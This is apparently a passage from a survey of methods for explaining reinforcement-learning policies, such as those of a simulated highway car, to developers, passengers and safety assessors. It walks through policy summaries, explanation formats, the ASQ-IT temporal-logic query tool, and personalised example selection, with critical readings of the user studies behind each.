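where P(a | s) is the probability the classifier gives to the action a that the car really took in state s, and n is the number of test states. If the probability is 0.9, that state contributes about −0.1, and if it is 0.1, the contribution is about −2.3. A set with no driving in the left lane would therefore lose points for every left-lane state that the classifier misjudged. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so a search program keeps the better ones and combines their drives into new sets.

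The researchers tested the summaries on 160 people with a deliberately faulty car. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only slowed down. Each participant saw five drives from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take over. People who had seen drives from the high-scoring set did significantly better and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

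This is encouraging, but Menkes and colleagues compared their summaries with one chosen for its low score, not with HIGHLIGHTS or with no explanation. Picking one of two paused scenes is also easier than deciding in time during a drive.

The score may not suit rare dangers either. It counts a state on an open road as much as one just before a crash, even though the researchers note that a passenger need not know about pointless lane changes on an open road. In the earlier example of ten hard-braking incidents, only 30 of 40,000 recorded states involved a car ahead braking hard. If a better summary raised the classifier's probability for the right action in all 30 from 0.1 to 0.9, the average score would rise by less than 0.002. The fault in the study was easier to find because it affected a whole lane.

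In a pilot study, people who saw collisions in a summary tended to associate the agent with other scenes of collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes. A summary for passengers should therefore include dangerous moments that the car handled well, so that passengers do not conclude that it always crashes.

### Computer-science experience and first impressions

People with the same task may still need different forms of explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) examined this with 231 people in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They took one small policy for driving a car on a three-lane highway and wrote it out in four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a program of if-else statements. All four contained the same information, and each participant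 saw only one.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended in a crash for some and at a finish line for others. They then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, stating how confident they were. After receiving the explanation, they answered the same questions again. The researchers measured the improvement as

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

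where δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who changes a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 into a right answer with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question.

The decision tree helped most. The researchers estimate that people who used it got about 1.3 more of the four questions right and scored about 2.5 points higher than people who used the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text more useful. A team that chose between the two based on those ratings would have picked the simplified text, which left users worse at predicting what the car would do.

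People with less computer-science experience did relatively better with the simplified text, and those with more found text less of an improvement over a program. One participant who was given the program called it "functionally useless" for the task. These differences by experience need confirmation because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer-science experience, about a dozen per format if evenly spread, and they rated that experience themselves.

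Seeing the car crash had a smaller effect than the study's abstract suggests. People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude towards the car, but they predicted its actions just as well and did not rate the explanation as significantly less useful or harder to use. The results on trust were inconclusive. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no difference, so a team has little reason to give visual learners clips and verbal learners text.

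A better way to choose a format is to see how well a person does with it. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a study by Silva and colleagues in which an assistant adapted its explanations to each person. People wrongly followed its advice less often when it considered both their performance and their preferences than when it considered only their preferences.

People without a technical background may still be able to use technical explanations. Septon and colleagues cite work by Anderson and colleagues, who studied how to explain reinforcement learning to "mere mortals" and found that reward decomposition contributed to people's understanding of an agent. Septon and colleagues recruited members of the public online, introduced Q-values in everyday language and required everyone to pass a quiz before starting. Their results suggest that a passenger could use a bar chart of rewards after a short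 lesson, but they did not test people who had no lesson.

### Summaries in ordinary language

Text can do more than restate a decision tree. *From Actions to Words*, presented at a conference on autonomous agents in 2026, describes SySLLM, a system that uses a language model to write the policy summaries mentioned earlier. A separate program first turns every state and action into words, such as "the agent is facing a locked door" and "pick up the key". The language model then uses these descriptions from many episodes to write an account of the agent's goals and habits. If the descriptions are too long to process at once, it summarizes them in parts and then summarizes the summaries. The model produces several versions, and the system picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual, to balance general patterns against specific details.

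Such a summary can include patterns that viewers of clips would have to work out for themselves. In a door-unlocking task, SySLLM's summary described an agent with a narrow field of view that kept to the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. In a room with moving obstacles, the summary described another agent that sometimes made unnecessary turns when the room was crowded. For a highway-driving agent, a sentence about weaving might save a developer from watching hours of uneventful driving.

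Although most participants preferred this text to clips, it did not make them significantly better at identifying agents. For one of the three agents, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent made turns that seemed random. That explanation is useful if it is true, but a language model can also give a plausible reason for a turn the agent made for no reason.

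To check the summaries, the researchers asked graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning to watch each agent for two minutes and write their own. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and scored each comparison 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' claims, and the students' summaries supported 84% of SySLLM's. Coverage was only 69% for the agent that was best at unlocking doors, and support was 77% for the agent among moving obstacles, although the paper describes both measures as consistently above 80%. All the students rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls.

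This method measures agreement with experts, not with the policy. The experts saw only two minutes of behaviour, so they could have missed a rare failure that SySLLM also missed. Both also knew the task, and anyone who knows it could guess that a successful agent avoids lava. The researchers also compared some claims with performance figures, but these are weak evidence about strategy. For example, they matched the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door with its 93% success rate, although an agent could succeed as often by a different route.

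Admoni (2026), who led the work on SySLLM, writes in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it reflects what the agent does. Her related research measures whether a language model's explanation emphasises the same features that drive the model's decision. That method concerns language models explaining their own decisions, whereas a policy summary describes another system's behaviour over many steps.

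A highway team could check many claims more directly by counting. For example, to check the claim that the car returns to the right lane after overtaking, the team can find every time the car overtook in 1,000 recorded drives and report how often it returned within ten seconds. The claim that the car "drives cautiously" is harder to check because the team first has to decide what counts as cautious. It might be better to leave such claims out of a summary for a safety assessor, even if they make it more pleasant to read.

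### Matching forms to the three highway users

The table below applies these findings to the developer, the passenger and the safety assessor. "Evidence" means a study found the form of explanation helpful for a similar task, although none of the participants was doing the highway user's job. "Conjecture" means the form seems to fit the need, but the studies above did not test it for that purpose.

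The assessor has the least evidence to draw on. Most of the studies asked people to recognise, predict or compare agents, and none asked them to estimate how often an agent would be in danger. CAPS might help an assessor because it can show how likely the agent is to fail from each group of states. However, Liu and colleagues tested whether those figures made people more confident that they understood the agent, and an assessor could gain that confidence and still approve a dangerous car.

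| User | Need | Suggested form | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Learn what the car is trying to gain | Bar charts of reward components for selected states | **Evidence**, from the highway and Pac-Man, by Septon and colleagues |
| Developer | Find out why the car weaves | The same charts for lane changes on an open road | **Conjecture** |
| Developer | Predict the actions of a simple policy | A complete decision tree with up to about ten endings | **Evidence**, from a maze by Narayanan and colleagues and a highway by Tambwekar and Gombolay |
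| Developer | Decide whether version B is better than version A | Both versions side by side where their results differ most | **Evidence**, from a small grid, by Solomon and colleagues |
| Passenger | Know when to take over because of a common fault | About five drives from which the car's actions are easy to predict | **Some evidence**, from the highway, by Menkes and colleagues, but only against low-scoring summaries |
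| Passenger | Recognise a rare danger in time | Clips of that danger from several seconds beforehand, including cases the car handled well | **Conjecture** |
| Passenger | Get a general idea of how the car drives | A short text, with a clip to illustrate each claim | **Conjecture**; *From Actions to Words* found that people prefer text to clips, but did not test the two together |
| Safety assessor | Know which hazards lead to crashes, and how often | Counts for each hazard, with a clip of each outcome | **Conjecture** |
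| Safety assessor | See how the car gets into danger | A graph with failure probabilities and adjustable detail | **Conjecture**; Liu and colleagues tested similar graphs for other purposes |

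## Letting users query the policy

A team can let users query the policy themselves instead of guessing which explanation they need. ASQ-IT answers queries about the highway car with video clips. It finds the clips using a kind of logic that engineers normally use to prove that a system meets its specification.

### Turning drives into searchable recordings

Before anyone asks a question, the team runs the agent in the simulator and records its trajectories. Someone who knows the domain also chooses the predicates and writes a function for each one that returns true or false for any state. For "in lane 1", the function checks whether the car's vertical position falls within that lane. For "behind", it compares the car's horizontal position with those of other cars in the same lane. The functions then label every recorded state automatically.

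Each moment of a drive then becomes a short list of the predicates that are true. Here are five made-up frames, one second apart:

| Frame | Lane | Behind another car? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | Yes |

The labels omit the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, so the search may not distinguish a relaxed drive from a near-crash. But ASQ-IT does not need the agent's Q-values or reward, so its library keeps the hazards that HIGHLIGHTS misses when the agent has not learned to recognise them.

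### "Eventually", "always" and "until"

A query has to describe how a situation develops over time. For this, Amitai and colleagues use linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, where a finite trace is simply a recording that ends. The logic combines predicates using "and" and "not", and adds operators for time. Three of them matter most, and the five frames illustrate each:

- **Eventually p**, written F p, is true if p holds in at least one frame. "Eventually lane 4" is true because of frame 5.
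- **Always p**, written G p, is true if p holds in every frame. "Always behind" is false for the whole recording because of frame 1, but true for frames 2 to 5.
- **p until q**, written p U q, is true if q holds in some frame and p holds in every frame before it. "Lane 1 until behind" is true because the car is in lane 1 in frame 1 and behind another car in frame 2.

There is also "next", written X, which moves the starting point forward by one frame.

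Users never see this notation. They fill in menus for the start of the clip, the end, and a constraint on what happens in between, and ASQ-IT builds the formula. Suppose a developer wants to see the car cross the whole road in traffic. They choose "lane 1" and "behind" for the start and "lane 4" for the end, and require that "behind" stays constant. The formula is

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

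where ∧ means "and". The car must start in lane 1 behind another car and, from the next frame on, stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. Frames 2 to 5 satisfy this. If the road ahead had been clear in frame 4, they would not. They would instead match a query in which the developer had chosen "changes" for the constraint, because the car would have stopped being behind another car at some point.

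### Searching in two passes

To find matching clips, ASQ-IT converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording one frame at a time and tracks how much of the query the frames have satisfied so far. A matching clip can begin and end anywhere in a drive, so the search takes two passes.

The first pass uses an automaton for "eventually, the query" and reads forwards until it reaches a frame where a match ends, which is frame 5 in the example. The second pass reverses the automaton for the query itself and reads backwards from that frame until it finds where the match begins, at frame 2. ASQ-IT turns frames 2 to 5 into a video, then resumes the search at the next frame and continues to the end of the library.

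Search time grows linearly with the length of the recordings. Over ten test queries, the search averaged about 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for building the automaton and 0.4 seconds for producing the videos. Long queries could be a problem, because in the worst case the automaton grows extremely quickly with the length of the formula.

A clip can also match a query without showing what the user had in mind. A car that starts in lane 1 and reaches lane 4 half a minute later may have done many other things along the way. The designers therefore set a minimum and maximum length for clips.

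### Lay users reading queries

In their first study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished suspiciously quickly. Participants had about ten minutes of training, with quizzes they had to pass, and could then try the system for as long as they liked.

Participants answered six multiple-choice questions. In two, they watched a video and chose the query that could have produced it. In another two, they read a description and chose the matching query, and in the last two, they read a query and chose the matching description. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 90% of participants were right on four of the six questions, and they also did better than chance on the other two.

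Two misunderstandings caused about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraint on the middle of the clip. The second problem is more serious for an explanation system, because a user who overlooks the constraint may think that clips of the car staying behind another vehicle show how it always changes lanes.

Participants rated the system as effective on three of four measures, but gave its efficiency neutral or slightly negative ratings. Several found the instructions confusing and said it became easier once they could experiment. The questions tested whether people could recognise the right query among four, which is easier than composing one, and did not test whether they had learned anything about the car.

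### Looking for the cause of a fault

The second study was closer to a developer's job. Amitai and colleagues built a car that drove normally until a trigger event, when a different policy took over and tried to hit other cars. The trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the trigger while thinking aloud. Eight used ASQ-IT, which showed up to four randomly chosen clips per query and could load more. Five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, with up to 40 available in order of importance.

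Participants first practised on a car with a different fault, choosing its trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found the right one, usually as soon as they queried it. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait to see which of the four appeared, and mostly based their answers on what they had seen most often.

For the main task, everyone watched two clips of the colliding car and suggested what might be triggering the fault. They then used their system to check their ideas and gave a final answer. The researchers gave 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for listing it among several possibilities, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for an unrelated one.

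| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Improved / unchanged / got worse | 4 / 4 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Named the exact trigger at the end | 4 | 1 |

The pattern favours ASQ-IT, but it could easily be chance. Five of the 13 people ended with the exact trigger. If the choice of system made no difference, at least four of those five would still be in the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time. The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. A final answer had to be a single trigger, so nobody could score 2 at the end. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had started on 2, so their scores had to rise or fall, compared with one of the eight ASQ-IT users. The HIGHLIGHTS group also began with better guesses, so it had less room to improve.

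A study this small is more useful for showing how people search. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their initial ideas, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. One ASQ-IT user first thought the car was speeding up to catch the traffic ahead, then noticed a different pattern in the clips and identified the exact trigger. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had the right answer among their ideas but dropped it for a vaguer one. One of the three complained that even 100 more videos would not help, because they needed something that could refute their idea.

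The task also suited the tool, because the researchers had defined the trigger using predicates that were in the menus. No query could have isolated a fault that began whenever the car exceeded 28 metres per second. One of ASQ-IT's designers ran every interview, which may have influenced participants, although this was true for both groups.

### Answers in words and diagrams

ASQ-IT users have to work out the general rule from the clips themselves. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, had designed a system that puts the rule into words. A person asks when the robot takes a certain action, and the system collects states in which the robot takes it, describes them with predicates, and shortens the description as far as possible.

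Merging cases shortens the answer. For example, the highway car might move left in two kinds of state. In both, a car is close ahead and the left lane is free, but only one has a car on the right. The car on the right makes no difference, so the answer becomes "I move left when a car is close ahead and the left lane is free."

That description is quicker to understand than a dozen clips. But according to Amitai and colleagues, it covers most of the relevant states, so it can omit the exceptions a safety assessor is looking for. They also point out that Hayes and Shah limited users to a fixed template for questions, required programmers to annotate the robot's code, and demonstrated the system on examples but did not run a user study.

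Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) present PolicyExplainer in *Why?*, a system that answers users' questions with diagrams. Users explore a map of the agent's states and expected rewards, pick a state, and ask why the agent takes an action there, why it doesn't take another, or when in general it takes that action. The "why" and "why not" answers are local explanations, and the "when" answer is a global one. The system trains a decision tree as a surrogate for the policy and highlights the features that lead the tree to each action. An agent may take the same action under many conditions, so users choose which conditions to view instead of seeing them all at once.

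Mishra and colleagues report that these diagrams promoted trust and understanding better than text produced by Hayes and Shah's technique, in tests that included a taxi, a box-stacking robot and drug recommendations for HIV patients. But trust in the agent is only desirable if it is warranted, and the answers depend on how well the tree matches the policy. The researchers intended the system for people with no background in reinforcement learning, but based its requirements on the literature and consultations with three reinforcement-learning experts.

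### Questions about a team of agents

Queries become harder to answer when several agents work together. In a search-and-rescue mission, an operator might ask when robots 2 and 4 will clear a blocked road. If each robot sees only its own surroundings and the robots have no shared clock, the recordings may not show which of two tasks came first.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) answer queries about robots with separate policies, and their answers show where the order of tasks is uncertain. Their 2022 method avoided this uncertainty because it dealt with teams under a single central policy. The newer method draws a diagram of each recorded mission, in which arrows connect tasks whose order is known. If there is no path between two tasks, either could have come first.

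Suppose the operator asks when robots 2 and 4 do task C. If task A always comes before C in the diagrams, and task B has no known order relative to C, the system answers that A must be complete and B may need to be. It can also explain why robots don't do a task under given conditions and what they do after finishing a task.

In a study, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly more accurately with these answers than with a version of Hayes and Shah's method, for all three kinds of question. They also rated the new answers higher. But the older method was not designed for teams, so the researchers had to apply it to each robot separately and combine the results, which made it a weak baseline. Participants also read prepared answers instead of asking their own questions, so the study tested the answers but not the querying.

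The method can return too many "may" conditions to tell an operator much. In the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, it found 153 things that may need to happen first and none that certainly do.

### Free text and what a language model can misread

Menus stop users from asking for things the search can't handle, but users have to learn how the menus work. A language model could let them type whatever they like. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations from such a model were as helpful as a human expert's and that users could ask follow-up questions. But helpful explanations can be wrong, and users may not notice invented facts in them.

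Tests of TalkToAgent, the dialogue system for the controller of four water tanks, give some idea of how often a model misreads the question. Kim and colleagues generated 90 questions and checked whether the system chose the right explanation tool. Accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest model, which had only descriptions of the tools, to 97.5% for the best model with a few worked examples. Many of the errors were fairly harmless because they involved requests, such as "keep the same action", that more than one tool could have handled. Newer models would probably do better.

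But all 90 questions were of types the system could answer, so the test does not show how reliably the model follows its instruction to return an error when a request falls outside its tools. Real users don't know what the tools cover. A passenger might ask how the car overtakes in general and receive an explanation of one lane change instead of an error.

A language model can also misrepresent the policy the user has in mind. If an operator asks how the agent compares with a simple on-off switch for the pumps, TalkToAgent writes a program for that switch and simulates it. The program may run without errors but do something the operator did not ask for. A second language model therefore checks each program and a third suggests repairs, for up to ten attempts. Repairs made failures much less common in tests on ten such requests. But the checker is also a language model, so it could misinterpret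 the request in the same way as the first. The main evaluation did not include users, so there is no evidence on whether they would notice such mistakes.

Amitai and colleagues are considering using a language model to translate free text into ASQ-IT queries. This would be safer than having the model describe the car's behavior, since users would still see real recordings. But a mistranslated query could return clips that don't match what the user asked for. Someone who asks to see the car "cut in" might get ordinary lane changes and conclude that it never cuts in. The system could reduce this risk by showing its translation in the menus before it searches. The first study suggests that most people could check a simple translation this way, but that some would overlook a wrong constraint.

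### Asking for clips that could prove you wrong

A query system shows only what matches the query, which users can easily forget. One participant in the fault study ended a query with "lane 1" because they wanted to challenge the car and perhaps see it crash. The interviewer had to explain that the system would return only drives in which the car reached lane 1, so the query excluded any drive in which it failed to get there.

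The same thing can happen to a passenger who believes that the car always returns to the right lane after overtaking. Suppose it really does so 90% of the time. If the passenger asks for clips that end in the right lane, all of them will support the belief. If the passenger leaves the end open and watches four clips chosen at random, the chance that all four show the car returning is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

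so two times out of three the passenger will still see no exception. The most informative query asks for overtakes that end in some other lane. ASQ-IT's menus make this awkward because they have no "not in" option, which participants asked for. The passenger would have to try the other three lanes one by one.

Some people look for contrary evidence without prompting. The participant who wanted to challenge the car later suspected that the fault occurred when the car was above another car in lane 2. They searched for that combination, then for "above" in other lanes, then for lane 2 without "above", and became more confident when only the combination produced the fault. But another ASQ-IT user grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which the researchers attributed to confirmation bias. A system could help by suggesting the opposite query after each search, though none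 of the systems here does this.

An empty result can also be misleading, because the library may not include a rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in three of every thousand drives has about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from 1,000 independent drives. A safety assessor therefore needs to know how many drives the library contains and what traffic they included. The assessor also needs a count of matches. The search would need some changes to supply one, because it currently resumes only after the end of each match and can miss a second match that overlaps the first.

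### When users don't know what to ask

The hardest limit to overcome is that people have to think of a question. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) tested whether it helps to combine queries with examples that an algorithm selects. Users edit a robot's situation, for example by moving a rescue robot to another square or removing a fire, then ask what it would do next. Unlike an ASQ-IT query, this can cover a situation that never came up in the recordings, but the answer gives only one action.

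Each of 24 participants learned about three robots, using a different method for each. In one method, an algorithm chose all the examples, in another, participants designed all of them, and in the third, they could mix the two. Every method allowed 25 examples, and the algorithm showed its examples in sequences of five. Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

People who could mix the methods scored higher on average than those who saw only the algorithm's choices (90% versus 68% for a recycling robot). Across the three robots, however, people's understanding of the policies did not differ statistically significantly between methods (p = 0.17). The algorithm-only condition also used another group's algorithm to select examples, so the conditions differed in both the algorithm and whether people could mix methods.

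Mixing did not clearly improve on having people design every example themselves, which suggests that people can often identify the gaps in their own knowledge. But the tasks made this easier by showing them the whole grid and every object in it. Many still had trouble with a navigation robot that had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot, perhaps because it could drive backwards and people who assume that robots drive forwards have little reason to check.

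Three-quarters of participants said they would like both kinds of example and would prefer to choose the proportions themselves. Amitai and colleagues have a similar plan for ASQ-IT, in which users would start with a HIGHLIGHTS summary and then ask about whatever caught their attention. They add that people who need only a general idea of the policy may be better off without queries, which take more effort.

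However, an opening summary can prompt questions only about what it contains. If HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the hard-braking driver, the summary will not prompt a passenger to ask about one.

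## Fitting a policy summary to what a person already believes

Passengers who don't know what to ask can still answer a quiz about what the highway car will do next, and a system could use their answers to choose clips that correct their mistakes. To choose well, the system needs a model of how people learn from clips, and people learn from them in different ways.

### Copying examples or inferring goals

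Suppose a passenger watches a clip in which the car comes up behind a slow vehicle and moves into the free left lane. Later the car is behind a slow vehicle again, but only the right lane is free. A passenger who reasons by imitation looks for the most similar clip, which helps little because the car can't move left this time. A passenger who infers goals has concluded from the clip that the car changes lanes to keep up its speed, so expects it to move right.

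Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested whether a summary has to suit the way its viewer reasons. They used programs to represent two kinds of viewer. One program imitates, predicting that the agent will do what it did in similar states. The other looks for rewards that would explain the examples, then works out which actions would yield the most reward. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour.

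The researchers then chose a summary for each program. For the imitating program, an algorithm added states to the summary one at a time, each time picking the state that most reduced the program's errors on the remaining states. For the goal-inferring program, an algorithm picked short sequences of behaviour that ruled out as many wrong rewards as possible.

They tried the combinations in three simulated tasks: a grid of coloured squares, a small version of Pac-Man, and an HIV simulator in which the agent decides whether to give a patient each of two drugs. Each program generally predicted the agent's actions best from the summary chosen for it. In Pac-Man, however, the goal-inferring program did about as well with the other program's summary.

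Next, 147 people each studied one summary of the grid agent or the HIV agent and predicted that agent's action in nine new states. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and drugs so that participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Programs, with the summary chosen for them | 67–78% | 78–100% |
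| Programs, with the other summary | 33% | 11–22% |
| People, with the imitation summary | 45% | 38% |
| People, with the goal-inference summary | 33% | 37% |

On the HIV task, people did significantly better with the imitation summary. 
78% of them described reasoning by imitation, and only one person described inferring goals. On the grid, the choice of summary made no difference. Inferring goals was described by 27% of people and imitating by 15%, while the other answers were too vague to classify.

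A summary built on the wrong assumption clearly did harm in the simulations, but in only one of the two tasks with people. Even that result could have another explanation, because the imitation summary showed 12 separate states while the other showed four sequences of three. Successive states of one patient are likely to be similar, so the sequences may have given everyone less variety to learn from.

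The 20 people who described inferring goals on the grid got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitating. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found a similar pattern among 25 people who had to explain their predictions about two simulated robots. Fifteen mostly referred to costs and rewards, and they predicted better than most of the others. Only two mostly copied earlier examples. These groups are small, and because people chose their own way of reasoning, inferring goals may just be a sign that someone was paying attention.

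Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more when a task is unfamiliar. If so, a new passenger might start by copying clips and begin to infer goals after a few drives. The summary that suited them at first would then no longer be the best one.

### Estimating a person's beliefs with a quiz

Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS) (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) fits the summary to the individual by quizzing users and choosing the examples for them. In the earlier system by Qian and Unhelkar, users who wanted a different summary had to design it themselves.

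PPS starts with the agent's true policy and a list of candidate policies that a user might think the agent follows. It represents the user's belief as a probability distribution over the candidates and aims to raise the probability of the true policy as far as possible.

Here is a made-up list for the highway car, with the probability that each policy would produce the action in two possible examples:

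| Candidate policy | Example 1: after overtaking, the car stays in the left lane | Example 2: behind a slow vehicle, the car moves left to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: overtakes, then stays left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Returner": overtakes, then moves back right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Follower": seldom overtakes | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Users A and B both give the true policy a probability of only 0.2, but they favor different wrong policies. User A gives the returner 0.6 and the follower 0.2, while user B gives the returner 0.2 and the follower 0.6.

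PPS starts without any of this information, so it gives every candidate the same probability. Qian and colleagues considered asking users to describe their beliefs, but users often don't understand an agent well enough to do so, and descriptions are hard to turn into probabilities. PPS therefore shows users a state and has them choose, from a list of possible actions, the one they think the agent will take.

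It picks the state s that minimises

H(h | a; s)

where h is the candidate policy the user has in mind, a is the user's answer, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of about 1.58 bits. To keep the example simple, suppose each question has only two answers, the action in the table or something else. Asking what the car does after overtaking would reduce the uncertainty to 1.23 bits on average, and asking what it does behind a slow vehicle would reduce it to 1.11. PPS would therefore ask about the slow vehicle. That question separates the follower from the other two policies, whereas someone who believes in the follower could give either answer to the other question.

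After a quiz of several questions, PPS finds the candidate z that best explains the answers and moves its estimate towards z. With the settings that Qian and colleagues used, their update simplifies to

new b(π) = [2 × old b(π) + 1(π = z)] / 3

where b(π) is the estimated belief in policy π, and 1(π = z) equals 1 for the candidate z and 0 for all others. If User A's first quiz points to the returner, the estimate for the returner rises from 0.33 to 0.56. A second quiz with the same result raises it to 0.70. The gradual change means that one careless quiz can't wipe out the evidence from earlier ones.

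### Choosing an example for each user

To predict what a user will learn from an example, PPS assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each candidate's probability is multiplied by the chance that the candidate would produce the action in the example, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If User A sees Example 1 and understands it, their belief in the truth becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.529

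But people sometimes miss the point of an example. PPS includes a probability of comprehension, which starts at 0.5 and then becomes the share of quiz questions the user has answered correctly so far. If the user doesn't understand the example, PPS assumes that their belief stays the same. User A's expected belief in the truth is therefore

0.5 × 0.529 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.365

The same calculation gives the other results:

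| | Belief in the truth at first | After Example 1 | After Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.200 | **0.365** | 0.222 |
| User B | 0.200 | 0.280 | **0.314** |

User B doubts that the car overtakes at all, so the best clip for them is Example 2, which shows it overtaking. That clip would teach User A very little because they already expect the car to overtake, so they should see Example 1 instead.

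PPS chooses examples greedily. It picks the best single example, updates its estimate of the user's belief, and then picks the next, because comparing every possible set of examples would take too long while someone is waiting. The comprehension figure doesn't affect the first choice, since it scales every possible gain by the same amount, but it does affect later ones. If the figure is low, the estimate of the user's belief changes little after each example, so PPS is more likely to choose another example that addresses the same mistake.

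In the same example, a designer who assumed that users had no preconceptions would give each candidate a probability of one third and show everyone Example 1. This would make no difference to User A, but User B would end up at 0.280 instead of 0.314. If PPS mistook User A for User B and showed them Example 2, User A would end up at 0.222 instead of 0.365. In this case a wrong guess about a person does more harm than making no guess, so personalisation depends heavily on how well the quizzes identify users' preconceptions.

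### Whether the quizzes and the summaries worked

Qian and colleagues tested PPS on two simulated robots. The first moves around a room with five doors and goes to the nearest odd-numbered door. Its 32 candidate policies cover every combination of doors it might use. The second carries out up to four rescue tasks, such as putting out a fire and delivering a first-aid kit, and its 24 candidate policies are the possible orders of those tasks.

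PPS estimated simulated users' beliefs acceptably well after about three quizzes of four questions each. These users answered exactly as PPS assumes people do, so the result shows that the mathematics works if those assumptions are right.

PPS had more trouble inferring what real people believed. The researchers recruited 33 people online and tried to give them a known belief by describing what each robot was meant to do. After three quizzes, PPS identified the assigned policy for 12 of the 33 people on the rescue task and only 2 on the navigation task. Random choices would get about one right on each task, so the navigation result is barely better than chance. For another 7 people on the rescue task and 12 on the navigation task, PPS chose a policy that agreed with the assigned one in about 96% of states.

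The quizzes may be only part of the problem. Participants' answers matched the description on an average of 9.1 of 12 rescue questions but only 6.0 of 12 navigation questions. Many had evidently not absorbed the belief they were supposed to hold, so PPS may have correctly inferred what they believed. The study can't separate these two explanations because nobody knows what the participants believed.

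A second study tested the more important question of whether personalised summaries help people learn. Thirty students came to the laboratory and saw the same six examples of a robot's old policy. The researchers then told them that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour. Each student saw three examples of the new policy, took two short quizzes, and saw three more examples. PPS chose the examples for half of the students, while the other half saw examples chosen without regard to their answers. Both groups took the quizzes, so practice at answering questions can't explain the difference between them.

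At the end, students ranked the robot's goals by priority and deleted false ones from the list. The group with PPS did better on both robots:

| | Same method for everyone | PPS |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 70.77% | 86.15% |
| Rescue | 76.92% | 88.46% |

The PPS group also scored higher on predicting the robot's next action and on choosing their own action as its teammate, but Qian and colleagues claim a significant improvement only for the questions about goals, and they don't give a test statistic for it. With 15 students per group, a few unusually able people could noticeably change the results. All the participants came from one university.

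This is still better evidence for personalisation than the I-CEE study of image classifiers, whose experimenters never estimated their participants' knowledge. But all 30 students had just learned the same old policy, so they probably shared many of the same wrong expectations about the new one. Comparing the PPS group with a third group, shown a fixed set of examples chosen for someone who expects the old policy, would have helped show whether the quizzes were necessary.

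The students seemed willing to tolerate the questions. Although nobody told them whether their answers were right, they rated the questions 5.27 out of 7 for importance to their learning, compared with 6.20 for the examples. Sixteen of the 30 said they would like to spend a quarter of their time on questions and the rest on examples.

### Testing and correcting beliefs about rewards

PPS treats a belief as a choice from a list of complete policies. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, instead estimate what a person believes about the agent's rewards, on the assumption that people infer goals. One of their agents is a robot that delivers packages, and its rewards are

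R = w₁ × mud crossed + w₂ × battery recharged + w₃ × steps taken

The weights are in the ratio −3 to 3.5 to −1, so crossing mud carries the same penalty as taking three steps. Participants know which features matter but not their weights.

Each demonstration rules out some weights. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, two steps must cost no more than the mud does:

2w₃ ≥ w₁

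If each step is worth −1, mud must be worth −2 or less. A viewer might then think the robot avoids mud however long the detour. The next demonstration limits how bad mud can be by showing the robot driving through it where a detour would have taken four extra steps.

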